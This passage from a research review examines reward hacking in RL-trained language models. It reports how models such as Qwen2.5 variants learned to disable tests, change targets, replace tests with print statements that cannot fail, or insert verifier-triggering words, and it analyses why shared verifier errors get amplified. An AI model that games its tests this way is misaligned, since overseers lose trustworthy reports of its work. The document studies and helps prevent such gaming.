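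The examples also influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always disabled the test, one of the tricks o4-mini had used. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat without seeing any examples, instead changed the target to a number it could reach.

That smaller model was one of two out of eight that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, which is closer to discovery. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) also reports that RLVR quickly learns the exploit in Countdown-Code, but 10% of the demonstrations there contained cheating. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) provides a clearer candidate for discovery, in a setting where an empty definition could earn the same reward as a correct solution. The base model's measured hacking rate was 0.0%, and it rose to 49.8% after the policy found the exploit during training, though a measured rate of zero doesn't rule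 out that the base model already hacked on rare occasions.

Rare exploits do not always become common during training. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a policy that had not been primed with the loopholes under study exploited them in only 5 of 76,800 training samples, and none became common. Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated in Countdown-Code even after fine-tuning on the cheating examples. Roussel tried seven times to make a Wordle player hack and failed each time, which also shows that a policy may leave an exploit unused even when it would raise the reward.

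### Errors that many problems share

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li and colleagues offer an explanation for both patterns. They trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems, each with 100 possible two-digit answers. In the main experiment, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer to each problem, so its false-positive rate was always 1 in 99. They varied only the number of problems for which the verifier accepted the same wrong answer.

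In theory, training can raise the score without changing the mix of accepted answers. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a problem 40% of the time and an accepted wrong answer 5% of the time. If training multiplies both probabilities by the same factor until they add up to 100%, they become 89% and 11%, and wrong answers make up 11% of accepted answers both before and after. Li and colleagues show that this happens at the exact optimum of training with a KL penalty, so policies at that optimum would generally repeat errors they already made.

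Ordinary training departs from this rule because all the problems share the same weights. An update that makes the answer 47 more likely on one problem also tends to make it more likely on others. Problems that accept 47 therefore push it up everywhere, and problems that reject it push it down everywhere. If the model gives this answer equally often on all *N* problems, *m* of them accept it, and the verifier accepts a fraction *V* of all answers, the net push is proportional to

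*m*(1 − *V*) − (*N* − *m*)*V* = *N*(*m*/*N* − *V*)

With 64 problems and *V* = 50%, an error that passes verification on 48 of them gets a push of 24 − 8 = +16. An error that passes on only one gets 0.5 − 31.5 = −31. Once the policy improves to *V* = 90%, the first error gets 4.8 − 14.4 = −9.6, so training would then suppress the error it had amplified. The formula indicates only a direction, because other interactions between problems were about as large in the experiment.

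The hacked share, averaged over problems, started at about 13%. It then changed as follows, in percentage points:

| Training method | Each error accepted on one problem | Same error accepted on all 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradients, Adam optimiser | −10.4 | +2.8 |
| GRPO with sampled answers | −10.3 | +66.3 |
| Plain gradient descent | −7.7 | +86.7 |

The small rise in the first row is unreliable, because one of the ten runs collapsed and the hacked share fell in the median run. With a learning rate three times as high, all ten runs amplified the shared error. The highest learning rates amplified even errors that were accepted on only one problem.

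To test the mechanism, Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, so that no problem could influence another. With separate copies, the number of problems that shared an error made almost no difference.

The result also affects which verifier flaws to repair first. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of accepted errors, so an audit that only counted errors would have rated them equally. Removing the one error that all problems shared left the policy with 98.7% accuracy, while removing errors specific to single problems left it with 90.9%. With the higher learning rate, the gap was 38 points.

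### Conditions that favour growth

Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies and found that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. A random error doesn't depend on what the output contains, so a policy cannot learn to trigger it. In one study they cite, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark when the rewards for 40% of the questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% when none were. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped.

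A systematic error depends on some feature of the output, and it becomes dangerous if the policy can produce that feature often enough to be rewarded for it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted such errors in a verifier for arithmetic problems. One version accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", and another accepted any containing "python". Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracies as 64.3% for the "Certainly" version and 0.6% for the "python" version, compared with 85.6% for a faultless verifier. The models that learned to write "Certainly" still did the arithmetic, while those that learned to write "python" produced code followed by an invented result.

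In further tests with three-token phrases, the outcome depended largely on how often the starting model already used the phrase and whether its answers containing the phrase tended to be right. Phrases that went with wrong answers led to collapse if they were common and faded away if they were rare. The verifier's initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. Egashira and colleagues also tested a verifier that accepted answers close to the correct one, then restricted it so that it accepted wrong answers on only one side of the correct one. The restricted version accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but led to a worse policy.

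Policies are also more likely to cheat when honest work earns little reward. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, let two small models replace the tests for LeetCode problems. Both tried this from the first training step, but they wrote real tests that their own programs failed. After about ten steps they mostly switched to solving the problems. From about step 25 they went back to replacing the tests, now with print statements that could not fail, and this soon became their dominant behavior. An auditor of the starting models would have seen many attempts to cheat but could easily have missed the use of print statements, which later worked.

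When Wu and Tang used easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer, still returned to cheating. Limiting how many correct answers could count towards each update made both models return to cheating sooner. A scarcity of correct answers can't explain every case, though, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could solve most Countdown-Code problems when it had not learned to cheat, yet it stopped solving them after seeing a few cheating examples.

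Training settings also affect how soon a policy starts hacking heavily. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 runs on LeetCode problems and noted when at least half of the outputs were hacks. Models that hacked more at the start did not always reach that point sooner, and the same starting model reached it at very different times under different training settings. Sampling more answers per problem made it happen sooner, and so did ordering the problems from easy to hard. With a better order for the same problems, the researchers could train for 96.6% longer before reaching that point.

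### What could reconcile the results

Zhang's exercises and Countdown-Code differ in several ways at once:

| | Zhang's Python exercises | Countdown-Code with cheating examples |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted error | Ordinary mistakes, specific to an exercise | Disabling the test, which works on every problem |
| Before reinforcement learning | About 15% of accepted programs failed the extra tests | Almost no cheating |
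| Models | 1 to 1.5 billion parameters | 7 to 8 billion for those that cheated most |
| Growth | None in 400 or 800 steps | Within 100 steps |

Li and colleagues suggest that the first row is the important one. Moya and colleagues' digit task fits this idea, because copying the hint worked on every prompt and the hacked share rose from 56.2% to 97.8%. Under their equation, the hacked share can grow or shrink. But nobody has measured how widely the accepted errors were shared in Zhang's experiments or in Countdown-Code. If the mechanism is right, training should also suppress errors specific to one exercise, but Zhang found that they persisted at about the same rate.

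A longer run might still have changed Zhang's result. The model trained on the train puzzles began to exploit its verifier only after about 250 steps, and Gupta and Joshi cite judge biases that policies took between 68 and 478 steps to exploit. But run length alone probably doesn't explain the result, since cheating in Countdown-Code rose sharply so early. Model size and family are harder to rule out. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and the Llama models often behaved differently.

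A decisive experiment would use one starting model and one set of programming exercises, and plant either errors specific to single exercises or one exploit that works on all of them. Both kinds should be equally common in the starting model's outputs. The researchers would vary the difficulty of the exercises and use trusted labels to measure the share of hacked solutions throughout several runs of each version. If hacks spread because they work across exercises, only the shared exploit should grow, even on easy exercises. If they spread because correct solutions are scarce, both kinds should grow on hard exercises and neither on easy ones. Repeating the experiment with a larger model and another model family would show how far the result generalizes.

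To tell whether a policy discovered an exploit or amplified an error it already made, the researchers would also have to search a very large sample of the starting model's outputs for each exploit that later became common. Finding none in 100,000 outputs would put the exploit's initial rate below about 3 in 100,000. To save compute, they could start with the outputs Zhang has released, which Li and colleagues recommend for estimating how widely a model's accepted errors are shared.

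### When the new success is on problems the starting model could not solve

An audit of the starting model is least informative about problems that the model rarely passes before training, because it has few accepted outputs to check. Zhang's data contain three such exercises, one for each model. The untrained models passed the original tests in only one, four and one of their 16 attempts. The audit found no errors in those accepted programs, but more than half of the programs rewarded in training failed the extra tests. Even four passes without an error are compatible with an error rate of 60%.

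In the running example, suppose the starting model passed the tests in 2% of its attempts at the new kind of program. A sample of 300 attempts would contain about six accepted programs, far too few to show whether the trained policy's 400 accepted programs contain old errors or new ones. The evaluator therefore needs trusted labels on the trained policy's programs, however thorough the first audit was.

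Those labels can also help predict the effect of further training. If 30% of the programs are wrong and each fails in its own way, the case resembles Zhang's, and the hacked share may stay roughly the same. If many of them use the same trick, and it would work on most other exercises, the evaluator should have it blocked before training continues and label new outputs soon afterwards. The same applies to a trick that appears only once or twice in the sample, because the cheating in Countdown-Code was almost absent when reinforcement learning began.

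Developers can remove some of these tricks earlier by checking the fine-tuning examples. Khalifa and colleagues followed the common practice of keeping every example that passed the tests, so they also kept the ones that cheated. A single check against the original problems would have removed those examples before the policy could learn from them. It would not have stopped Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat without such examples.
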